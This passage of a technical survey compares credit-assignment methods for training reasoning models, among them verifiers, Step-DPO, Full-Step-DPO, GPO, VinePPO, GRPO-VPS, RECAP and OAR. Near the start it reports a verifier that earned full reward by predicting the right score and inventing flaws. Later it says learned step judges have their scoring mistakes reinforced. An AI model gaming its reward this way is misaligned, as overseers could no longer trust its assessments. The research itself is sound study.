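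DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives a score. At first it could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws, another case of a right answer for wrong reasons. DeepSeek then added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

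The proof-writing model also assesses its own work. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of its reward and a score for the self-assessment makes up the other 24%, so admitting errors raises its reward. With many rounds of writing and checking, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. DeepSeek still used GRPO, so all tokens in a response shared one weight, but the reward now depended on the whole argument.

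*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which covers training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, takes the same precaution. It instructs the judge not to accept a correct answer, polish or confidence as a substitute for checking the argument.

### Sound openings with wrong answers

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (October 2026) measured how well a trace's result reflects the reasoning before it in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They cut traces from two 30-billion-parameter models after 90% of the reasoning and had the models finish them again. On hard problems, short traces that had reached the right answer did so again as little as 74% of the time on average. A substantial fraction of traces with wrong answers had been on course for the right one. The mismatch was largest for short traces, whether the original answer was right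 or wrong.

Qian and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 74% that at least 90% of the tokens in those successful traces are of low quality. On a hard problem, the model's chance of success before it writes anything is probably well below 74%, so most of these openings had raised it. The measurement does show that the last tenth of a trace can determine the reward for the whole trace.

Their remedy replaces each trace's reward with the average result of eight new endings. If a trace with a wrong answer still gets a positive weight, they substitute one of its successful endings. Nemotron-3-Nano trained this way scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 91.5% for GRPO and 91.9% for GRPO with eight times as many traces. For the Qwen model, the gain over GRPO was only one point. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the AIME tests themselves, which makes small differences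 less reliable.

### Chosen traces that become less probable in DPO

Penalizing a failed trace can also affect text that the trace doesn't contain. In DPO, the margin between two traces can grow while both become less probable. Several groups reported this in 2024, including Pal and colleagues in their paper on Smaug. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The lost probability can go to equally good responses, which is harmless, but it can also go to bad ones.

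They reproduced the effect with a single question and one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more probable.

The reason lies in how the model computes its probabilities. It represents the text so far as a vector h, and the logit of a token y is the product w(y) · h, where w(y) is that token's own vector. For a pair of one-token responses, the normalizing terms cancel:

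log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = (w(y⁺) − w(y⁻)) · h

Training widens the margin by moving h in the direction w(y⁺) − w(y⁻). If the token vectors stay fixed, this changes every token's logit in proportion to w(y) · (w(y⁺) − w(y⁻)), including the logits of tokens that appear in neither response.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). Moving h in that direction lowers the logit of "Never", leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes". The subtraction cancels the first component, which "No" and "Never" share and which distinguishes them from "Yes", so the update doesn't include it.

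For longer responses, the vectors h also matter. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

and find that pairs with high scores, whose responses are similar in this sense, cause most of the displacement. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding a likelihood term for the chosen response.

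These experiments didn't involve mathematical reasoning, but two attempts at the same problem often share notation, intermediate results and whole lines of algebra. In DPO's loss, only an opening that both traces share word for word cancels out, so lowering the probability of similar text later in the rejected trace can also lower the probability of the chosen trace. Step-DPO's pairs, which differ in a single step, may still have this problem because the right and wrong versions of a step can look much alike.

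### The same effect in GRPO

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in GRPO. They sampled eight traces per question from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the right traces changed, and restored the original model. That probability rose very little for some questions and fell for others.

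Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the weights of the failed traces set to zero. The right traces then usually gained much more, several times as much on many of the worst questions. Those questions tended to have failed traces that were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. One failed trace correctly listed the primes below 30 but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it counted eight odd primes instead of nine. GRPO penalized every token of this trace, including the correct list.

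Their analysis attributes the harm to certain tokens in failed traces. The model represents the context of these tokens much like a context in a correct trace, and its prediction errors are similar in both places. Their remedy, NTHR, estimates how much each token in a failed trace lowers the probability of the correct traces, and reduces the penalty on the most harmful tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

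| Model | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are small, and a single problem on the 2024 AIME, one of the five benchmarks, changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 points. Ignoring failed traces altogether lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 39.8%, so penalizing them also helps the model learn something useful.

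*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools. It finds that the effect is worse when right and wrong responses are very similar, and when the model assigned the wrong responses low probability. The second condition fits the rule that the same weight moves an unlikely token's logit further than a likely one's.

Displacement is probably more dangerous in DPO than in GRPO. If a GRPO update shifts probability toward wrong answers, those answers are likely to appear in later groups and get negative weights. A fixed set of DPO pairs may never contain such answers, so the loss can keep falling while the model gets worse. Accuracy need not fall when particular correct traces become less likely, because other correct traces may have become more likely.

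### What a right answer implies about the steps

A right answer is weak evidence that each step in a trace is sound. In the notation of Wen and colleagues' proof, it multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by u/v, where u and v are the probabilities that sound and unsound traces reach the right answer. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound and sound traces always succeed. If unsound traces succeed 5% of the time, a right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning from 50% to 95%. If they succeed 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 56%. A right answer is no evidence for the soundness of a step that doesn't affect it. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that any particular step is flawed, since a trace can go wrong in its last few lines.

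The written steps may also have little influence on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzles and similar tasks. They cut the reasoning short at each token, had the model answer immediately, and compared its confidence in its final answer with its confidence after the full reasoning. By this measure, the reasoning's influence declined during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. In a second test, another model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and this became harder on 17 tasks.

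Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model probably didn't need the written steps. This is less likely to be true of problems the model can't solve without reasoning. Rewarding the two measured properties directly, along with correct answers, improved both without reducing accuracy.

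## Making DPO's credit step-specific

When the two traces in a DPO pair share an opening, its terms cancel in the loss, so the pair assigns credit only to the text after the split. Developers can therefore direct credit to a single step by building pairs that share every step up to a chosen point, differ in the next step and end there. They then apply the ordinary DPO loss, treating the shared steps as part of the question and comparing the two differing steps instead of whole traces.

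Credit is still uniform within the compared step, but earlier steps get none, and the pair contains no later ones. The hard part is now building the data, which requires deciding where to split each trace and which candidate step is better.

### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, split each pair at the first wrong step. They argued that most wrong solutions begin correctly, so rejecting a whole solution also penalizes sound steps. Their procedure has three stages:

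1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each of these solutions and marks the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model tries again from the correct steps before it. When a new attempt reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen step.

In one pair, the model must find −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, while the chosen step divides by 12 and correctly gets a remainder of 3. Because the third stage relies on the final answer, a chosen step can still be flawed, so a person or GPT-4 may have to check the chosen steps too.

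The procedure produced about 10,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems for two models that had first learned from example solutions.

| Model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 64.7% |

With equal numbers of pairs, Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger. Training on the full dataset raised MATH accuracy by 1 to 3 points across all eight models Lai and colleagues tried. Accuracy also depended on who wrote the chosen steps. When GPT-4 wrote these corrections, the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1%, which Lai and colleagues attribute to the low probability the model gave GPT-4's wording.

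### Avoiding an error and recovering from it

Step-DPO builds pairs only from traces with wrong final answers, so it would skip the running example and use the failed trace that makes the same sign error and ends with x = −1. GPT-4 would mark step 2 as the first error. In the resulting pair, "That gives 5 − 2x + 6 = 1" would be the chosen step and "That gives 5 − 2x − 6 = 1" the rejected one. Training on this pair makes the sign error less likely, which is consistent with its advantage of −0.4.

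But the pair ends there, so it doesn't train the model to catch the error after making it, even though the correction had the largest advantage in the trace. The earlier pair of whole traces taught the model to recover from the error but not to avoid it. Either skill would raise the model's success rate on this problem, from 50% to 60% if it never made the sign error, or to 66% if it made the error as often as before but always caught it.

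*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) adds a second training stage for this purpose, called Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO). In each preference pair, the shared opening includes the wrong step. The chosen continuation flags the mistake and then gives the correct step, while the rejected one is what came next in the failed solution. In the running example, the chosen continuation would be "No: −2 times −3 is +6" and the rejected one would be "So −2x − 1 = 1". The method reuses Step-DPO's published data, which yielded 8,416 of these pairs without new labels.

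Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Step-DPO alone raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. With the second stage, the gains were 1.1 and 0.7 points, though the extra training may account for some of this small difference. Training Qwen2-7B-SFT only on the correction pairs lowered its MATH score from 53.9% to 53.1%. The pairs also place every correction immediately after the error, which is an easier case than noticing a mistake many lines later.

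### Weighting every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one. They keep whole traces and give each step its own weight, so that the update for a pair is proportional to

β σ(−m) [ Σᵢ αᵢ⁺ ∇ log π(s⁺ᵢ) − Σᵢ αᵢ⁻ ∇ log π(s⁻ᵢ) ]

αᵢ⁺ = exp(γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γrⱼ), αᵢ⁻ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ)

Here s⁺ᵢ and s⁻ᵢ are the i-th steps of the chosen and rejected traces, rᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model, and γ sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. The weights are larger for high-scoring steps in a chosen trace and for low-scoring steps in a rejected one.

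The process reward model needs no separate step labels, because Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labeled every step with the outcome of its solution, as IPVRM does with prefixes. The next table assumes a model that has learned the exact value after each step, and uses the paper's γ of 0.5. It pairs the running example with the failed trace that shares its first two steps, and gives weights as multiples of βσ(−m).

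| Step | Score, chosen trace | Score, rejected trace | Weight from chosen | Weight from rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up (shared) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.23 | −0.21 |
| 2. Sign error (shared) | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.19 | −0.26 |
| 3. Error caught / error continued | 0.9 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.27 |
| 4. Right answer / wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.27 |

The shared steps no longer cancel exactly. The sign error has a net weight of −0.07, so this pair trains the model both to avoid the error and to recover from it.

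The effect is fragile, however. With scores between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.5, the largest weight in a trace is at most 1.65 times the smallest. No step in a chosen trace can have a negative weight, so if only the chosen trace contained the sign error, the update would still reinforce it. The weights in each trace also add to 1, which has the same effect as length normalization. If the rejected trace took eight steps to reach its wrong answer, its weight on the sign error would shrink to −0.12, and the net weight would become +0.07.

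These are the MATH results:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

The largest differences arise because ordinary DPO collapsed. When Lai and colleagues applied DPO to the same Qwen2-7B-SFT, it improved the model slightly. A 35-point lead over DPO is therefore due more to how Xu and colleagues trained the baseline, which they don't describe, than to credit assignment.

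Full-Step-DPO's lead over Step-DPO is more informative, but it is only 0.3 and 0.5 points on the two stronger models. It is larger on the other two, where Step-DPO had to use its published pairs, whose steps came from different models, while Full-Step-DPO built up to 16 pairs per problem from newly sampled solutions. The step scores probably contribute something, since accuracy fell when γ was too low or too high.

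### Resampling from a critical step

*GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own success rate to choose where the two traces in a preference pair diverge. It divides a trace into at most 15 steps and has the model finish the problem four times after each one. A step's estimated advantage is the change in the share of right answers. The method keeps the trace up to and including the step with the highest advantage, samples one successful and one failed ending from there, and trains on the pair with ordinary DPO.

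In the running example, the correction is the step with the highest advantage. Both traces in the new pair would therefore contain the sign error and the correction, and these shared steps would cancel. Only the last line would get weight, and the model already succeeds nine times out of ten after the correction. Splitting just before the correction would train the model to make the correction.

The estimates are also noisy. With four continuations from each point, the estimated change between two points that both have a value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.35. Among 15 steps, the one with the highest estimate can easily be highest by chance.

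Even so, the choice of step seems to matter. In a test on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Yu and colleagues combined the procedure with PPO and reached 87.9%. Restarting from a random step gave 79.9%, about the same as ordinary PPO. The results with DPO, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | GPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
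| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

Each AIME gain is two problems out of 30. The paper also proves that a form of DPO with advantage-based preferences at every step amounts to weighting steps by their advantage, but its experiments used a different procedure.

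To check whether GPO finds the steps that people consider critical, a survey asked 50 students which of four steps was most critical to the model's failure. Between 44% and 88% of them picked GPO's step, depending on the question. However, on the question with the most agreement, that step was a miscount, which should have a negative advantage. It is therefore unclear whether GPO's estimates find the steps that its formula defines as critical.

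### Who labels the steps, and at what cost

| Method | What determines the credit | Cost of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step | One check per failed solution, then new attempts until one succeeds |
| SFS-DPO | Step-DPO's labels | None beyond Step-DPO's |
| Full-Step-DPO | A model trained on final answers scores every step | 32 solutions per problem, 8.5 hours of GPU time in total |
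| GPO | The highest estimated advantage | Up to 60 continuations per trace, making data preparation 1.8 times as expensive |

Other methods combine these sources. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues label steps automatically with a tree search. *CPL* (2024) puts estimated advantages into the loss, on the grounds that pairs built around the first error cover too few ways of solving a problem. *TPO* (2024) adjusts each step's reward according to how similar the step is to its counterpart in the other trace. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods in which a language model judges each step of a long trace.

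None of the comparisons with DPO holds the full cost equal. Lai and colleagues used the same number of pairs for both methods, but a program can label whole traces for almost nothing, while each of their step pairs needs a judgment from a person or GPT-4. The same budget would buy many more pairs for ordinary DPO. The extra pairs might not help much, though, since Pang and colleagues gained little from doubling their data.

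Better labels for whole traces can also be as effective as step labels. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) had a language model grade eight attempts at each problem from 0 to 1, each using a different strategy, and used the grades to build pairs of whole traces. On three mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 48.3% before training, 50.4% with Step-DPO, 54.2% with the graded pairs and 56.5% with both. Each test set had only 150 problems. The graded pairs also taught the model which strategy to choose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

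### Traces of thousands of tokens

Most of this evidence comes from short solutions to school mathematics with clearly separated steps. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) tested step pairs on traces of up to 8,192 tokens. The models first learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1 and were then trained with DPO, Step-DPO or GRPO on the same data budget.

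At four points in a trace, their version of Step-DPO samples two candidates for the next step and estimates each one's chance of success from eight continuations. A pair enters the training data only if one candidate's chance is at least about 1.5 times the other's. Because this method doesn't look for the first error, a pair can come after a mistake. In the running example, about 20% of pairs sampled just after the sign error would contain one correction and one failure to correct it. Such a pair would train the model to recover from the error, which the original Step-DPO doesn't do.

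The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and logic.

| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

Step pairs improved on DPO by 6 to 8 points, much more than Lai and colleagues found on short solutions. But GRPO did about as well with one outcome reward per trace, so uniform credit alone can't explain why DPO fell behind. GRPO learns from newly sampled traces, which may be just as important. The shared budget also excludes labeling, which takes up to 64 continuations per problem. To save computation, Xiong and colleagues had a small model write the continuations for the easier benchmarks.

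GPO's results are weaker evidence about long reasoning, although its starting model normally writes long traces. Before training, Yu and colleagues measured that model at 71.6% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on AIME 2024, far below DeepSeek's official scores of 92.8% and 55.5%, as listed by Xiong and colleagues. Yu and colleagues limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens or fewer. If a similar limit applied in testing, part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish within it. In a separate test on puzzles with about 190 lines of reasoning, they treated every 15 lines as one step, and GPO scored 36.0% against 29.0% for DPO, a difference of 14 questions out of 200.

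The choice of label matters more when a model backtracks. In a long trace, the first wrong step may be one the model would have corrected later. A first-error label penalizes that step as heavily as a mistake that ruins the answer. Sampled continuations would show little difference between the two candidates, so the pair would fall below the threshold and be discarded. But sampling takes more compute as the remaining text gets longer. Xiong and colleagues discarded traces of more than 8,192 tokens, which is about a third of the average length Zhang reports for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME.

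## Making GRPO's credit step-specific

Researchers can test the criticism more directly with GRPO than with DPO, because they can keep the questions, sampling and answer check the same and change only the token weights. If uniform credit limits GRPO, better weights should produce a better model for the same amount of computation. The fair comparison is with a model trained by ordinary GRPO. Some papers highlight the larger gain over the untrained model, but much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning itself.

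### Restarting from the middle of a trace

The most direct way to find a step's advantage is to measure it, as VinePPO does. This method, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, is PPO without the value network. At the end of each step, it feeds the partial trace back to the model and samples nine new endings. The share that reach the right answer is the estimated value at that point, and the change in value over a step is the weight on each of its tokens. The model doesn't train on the sampled endings.

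Here is one plausible result for the running example:

| Step | Right answers before | Right answers after | Estimated advantage | Exact advantage | GRPO, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set-up | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | −0.11 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2. Sign error | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | −0.33 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3. Error caught | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 | +0.78 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4. Answer | 8 of 9 | 1 (the reward) | +0.11 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

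With nine restarts per point, the sign error gets a negative weight about 96% of the time. With one restart, it would get a negative weight 45% of the time, a positive weight 5% of the time, and zero otherwise. Even with nine restarts, noise alone gives the harmless set-up a nonzero weight in about 81% of cases. Noise may also explain one of the paper's own examples, where two routine lines in the addition of fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues found nothing meaningfully wrong or insightful in either.

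The four restart points require 36 endings, about as much text as 22 complete traces if the steps are equally long. GRPO could instead generate 22 more traces from the start. The sign error would appear in four or five of them, which is useful evidence against it. But the correction appears in only one trace out of 45, so GRPO would need about 400 traces for it to appear nine times. Restarting is therefore most useful for rare steps that change the outcome.

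Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters, on MATH and GSM8K separately. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four cases, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and a modified form of DPO, and its lead was larger on MATH. At the same accuracy on training problems, it also did better on new ones. Every method trained on 64 traces per question, not counting VinePPO's restarts.

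On MATH, a VinePPO training step took 583 seconds with the larger model, compared with 312 for PPO. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time because it needed only 36% as many steps. For the smaller model, the paper reports a third of the time, but VinePPO needed a ninth as many steps and each took nearly five times as long on average, which would come to about half the time. The timing comparison leaves out GRPO, whose steps should be faster than PPO's because it has no value network to train.

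Kazemnejad and colleagues also show why PPO is a poor test of step-specific credit. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, measured the value of each with 256 continuations, and checked whether PPO's value network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the network picked the best step only slightly more often than the one in five expected by chance. Yet its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in the true values. A network could achieve this largely by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, even if it couldn't identify the best next step.

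This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO worked best at λ = 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel. Kazemnejad and colleagues also chose λ = 1 for PPO after a search. VinePPO therefore outperforms their PPO both because its values are more accurate and because its weights exclude the noise from later steps.

The responses in this experiment had at most 1,024 tokens. Restarting K times at each of T equally long steps produces about as much text as KT/2 complete traces. With 100 steps and nine restarts per step, that is equivalent to 450 traces, or about 10 million tokens if each trace is as long as DeepSeek-R1's average on the 2025 AIME. Using longer segments reduces the number of tokens generated but makes credit assignment less precise.

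### Learned step judges

A learned PRM avoids the extra sampling because it can score every step of a trace in one pass, but training reinforces its scoring mistakes. Suppose each update uses 512 traces with 20 steps each, and the PRM wrongly gives a high score to one step in a thousand. About ten steps per update then get undeserved high scores, and the update makes the text in those steps more probable, so more of it appears in the next batch.

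The judge was also trained on solutions by earlier models, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs diverge from those solutions. The "dhdhdhdh" in Karpathy's training run was an extreme case. An exact answer check limits this problem, since nonsense doesn't produce the right answer.

*GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with and without a learned PRM, using the same training procedure. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. It also includes S-GRPO, which scores segments by making the model stop and answer at several points in a trace, and the paper's own method, also called GRPO-VPS.

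| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| GRPO with a learned PRM | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| S-GRPO | 39.1% | 49.6% |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 52.3% |

The PRM made almost no difference on average, and S-GRPO did worse than GRPO with both models. These results agree with DeepSeek's experience that PRMs add little to training, but they don't show whether the model exploited the judge or whether a better judge would help.

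### Measuring progress towards the known answer

GRPO-VPS uses the answer key to judge intermediate steps. It divides a trace into segments, each with about the same number of high-entropy tokens. At the end of each segment, it appends the right answer to the text so far and computes the probability that the model gives to that answer. This probability is the model's confidence, Cₖ. The weight on segment k of trace i is

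Rᵢ − mean(R) + 1.2 (Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁)

so a segment gets extra weight if it makes the right answer more probable. The calculation requires no new endings and no second model.

If the confidence in the running example equals the values in the first section's table, the sign error gets 0.5 − 0.48, or +0.02, and the correction gets +1.46. In a failed trace, the same error gets −0.98. Compared with GRPO, GRPO-VPS gives the error almost no reward when the trace recovers and a larger penalty when the trace fails.

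If confidence always equalled value, the added term would be 1.2 times the exact advantage. The average update would keep its direction, with less noise relative to its size. But confidence measures how likely the model is to give the right answer without writing the remaining steps. A model that can't solve the equation without writing them could have very low confidence after the set-up, even though it solves the problem half the time when it does write them. The method may therefore give too little credit to steps that prepare later work and too much to the step that first reveals the answer.

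GRPO-VPS outperforms ordinary GRPO by 2.6 points with the smaller model and 1.1 with the larger. About 2.0 of the 2.6 points come from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. With the larger model, GRPO-VPS was only 0.3 points ahead of GRPO with a learned PRM. Wang and colleagues also report traces 11% and 14% shorter than GRPO's, but the average lengths they give exceed their stated limit of 3,072 tokens, so this result is hard to interpret.

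Reasoning models often state an answer in the middle of a trace and then keep going. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents DASH, a method that checks each of these intermediate answers against the answer key. DASH gives text a positive weight if it leads to a right intermediate answer and a negative weight if it leads to a wrong one, regardless of whether the trace's final answer is right.

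The running example contains no answer before the end, so DASH would give it the same uniform credit as GRPO does. If the model had first written x = −1 and then found its mistake, DASH would penalize the text leading to x = −1 and reward the correction.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and averaged its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Without DASH | With DASH |
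|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 59.5% |

Removing GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation helped more than adding segment credit, although combining the two worked best. DASH also changes the reward for the whole trace by giving partial credit to a failed trace that reached the right answer at some point. Without this partial credit, GRPO with DASH averaged 54.6%, less than plain GRPO, so the segment weights alone don't explain the gain. DASH improved on GRPO by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and by 4.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

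### Redundant steps

A step can be correct and still contribute nothing, for example by repeating an earlier line or starting a branch that the model abandons. Uniform credit reinforces such steps whenever the trace succeeds. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, which is designed to identify these steps from the structure of the argument.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labels the links between steps in each trace without access to the known answer. A later step may require an earlier one, use it as context or only restate it. RECAP gives the final answer a score of 1 and passes that score backwards along the links. It divides each step's score among the earlier steps that step depends on, with more going to required steps than to context and nothing to steps it only restates. Steps with no path to the final answer get zero.

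RECAP then multiplies each score by a factor based on the change in the model's log-probability for the known answer. In a successful trace, the factor is larger for steps that made the right answer more probable. In a failed trace, it is smaller for such steps, which protects them from part of the penalty. Finally, RECAP rescales the scores so that their average over the tokens of the trace is 1. If w is the rescaled score of a step and Â is GRPO's weight for the trace, the new weight is

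Â (0.7 + 0.3w)

Suppose the annotator decides that the correction in the running example requires the set-up and uses the sign error as context, and that context counts half as much as a requirement. If the steps are equally long and we ignore the second factor, the four scores before rescaling are 0.67, 0.33, 1 and 1. If GRPO's weight is +1, RECAP's weights are +0.97 for the set-up, +0.83 for the sign error, and +1.10 for both the correction and the last line. The second factor would lower the sign error's weight further, but never below +0.7. RECAP keeps most of GRPO's uniform credit and can't give a step in a successful trace a negative weight.

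With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks: 87.7% versus 84.4% on GSM8K, 74.2% versus 72.2% on MATH-500, 26.7% versus 24.2% on AIME 2024, and 12.5% versus 8.8% on AIME 2025. RECAP's traces were also 8–31% shorter. According to three language models that labelled the test traces, 19–25% of the steps in GRPO's traces had no path to the final answer, compared with 5–6% in RECAP's.

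Zhou and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. The next table weights each benchmark by its number of problems. Its GRPO row applies the same weighting to the paper's separate results.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 |
| RECAP | 81.9% | 352 |
| Without the dependency scores | 78.3% | 459 |
| Without the answer probability | 81.3% | 370 |
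| Dependency scores shuffled among the steps | 79.1% | 340 |
| Random dependency scores | 78.5% | 343 |

RECAP's gain in accuracy depended on matching the scores to the right steps, since shuffled and random scores gave about the same accuracy as GRPO. This is some of the clearest evidence that information about individual steps can help. But shuffled and random scores shortened the traces at least as much as the real ones did, so the shorter traces don't show that RECAP identified redundant steps.

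The version without dependency scores relied only on changes in the probability of the known answer, much as GRPO-VPS does, and was slightly less accurate than GRPO. This suggests that the benefit depends on how a method uses this signal. The result doesn't refute GRPO-VPS, because the two methods use the signal in different formulas.

RECAP also uses information that GRPO doesn't have. For its training run, Claude Haiku 4.5 annotated more than 120,000 traces, so some of the improvement may come from Haiku's mathematical ability. The same may be true of Step-DPO when GPT-4 labels the errors.

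### Weighting tokens by importance

Other methods select individual tokens that matter, instead of working with steps. The 80/20 rule trains only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain. In the running example, if each point offers only two options, entropy is 0.50 where the model makes the sign error one time in five, 0.35 where it catches the error one time in nine, and 0.06 at a token with probability 0.99. The rule would therefore tend to keep both decisions and drop the routine text between them.

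Selecting tokens by entropy determines which points in the trace the model learns from, which could reduce noise. It doesn't change which option the average update favours at a given point, because entropy depends only on the text before the token.

A related method adds a bonus to the weight of uncertain tokens, whether the trace succeeded or failed. A cap tied to the size of the trace's advantage limits the bonus. Where the cap doesn't apply, the bonus depends only on the preceding text, so it acts as a baseline and contributes nothing to the average update. Any benefit must come from the cap, from clipping, or from how the bonus changes the noise in the updates.

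Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* that a token can be uncertain without affecting the answer, for example when several wordings would work. Their method, OAR, gives more weight to tokens that influence the model's final answer. One version, OAR-P, replaces each token in turn with a meaningless padding token, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and measures how much the probabilities of possible answers change. Another version, OAR-G, needs less compute because it uses a gradient to estimate the influence of all tokens at once.

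OAR converts the influence scores to a scale from 0 to 1. It lowers the weight of tokens below a threshold, raises the weight of those above it, and rescales the weights so that their average stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.4, a token with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25 before rescaling, and one with a score of 1 gets a weight of 3. The weights are never negative, so every token keeps the sign of the advantage that GRPO gave its trace.

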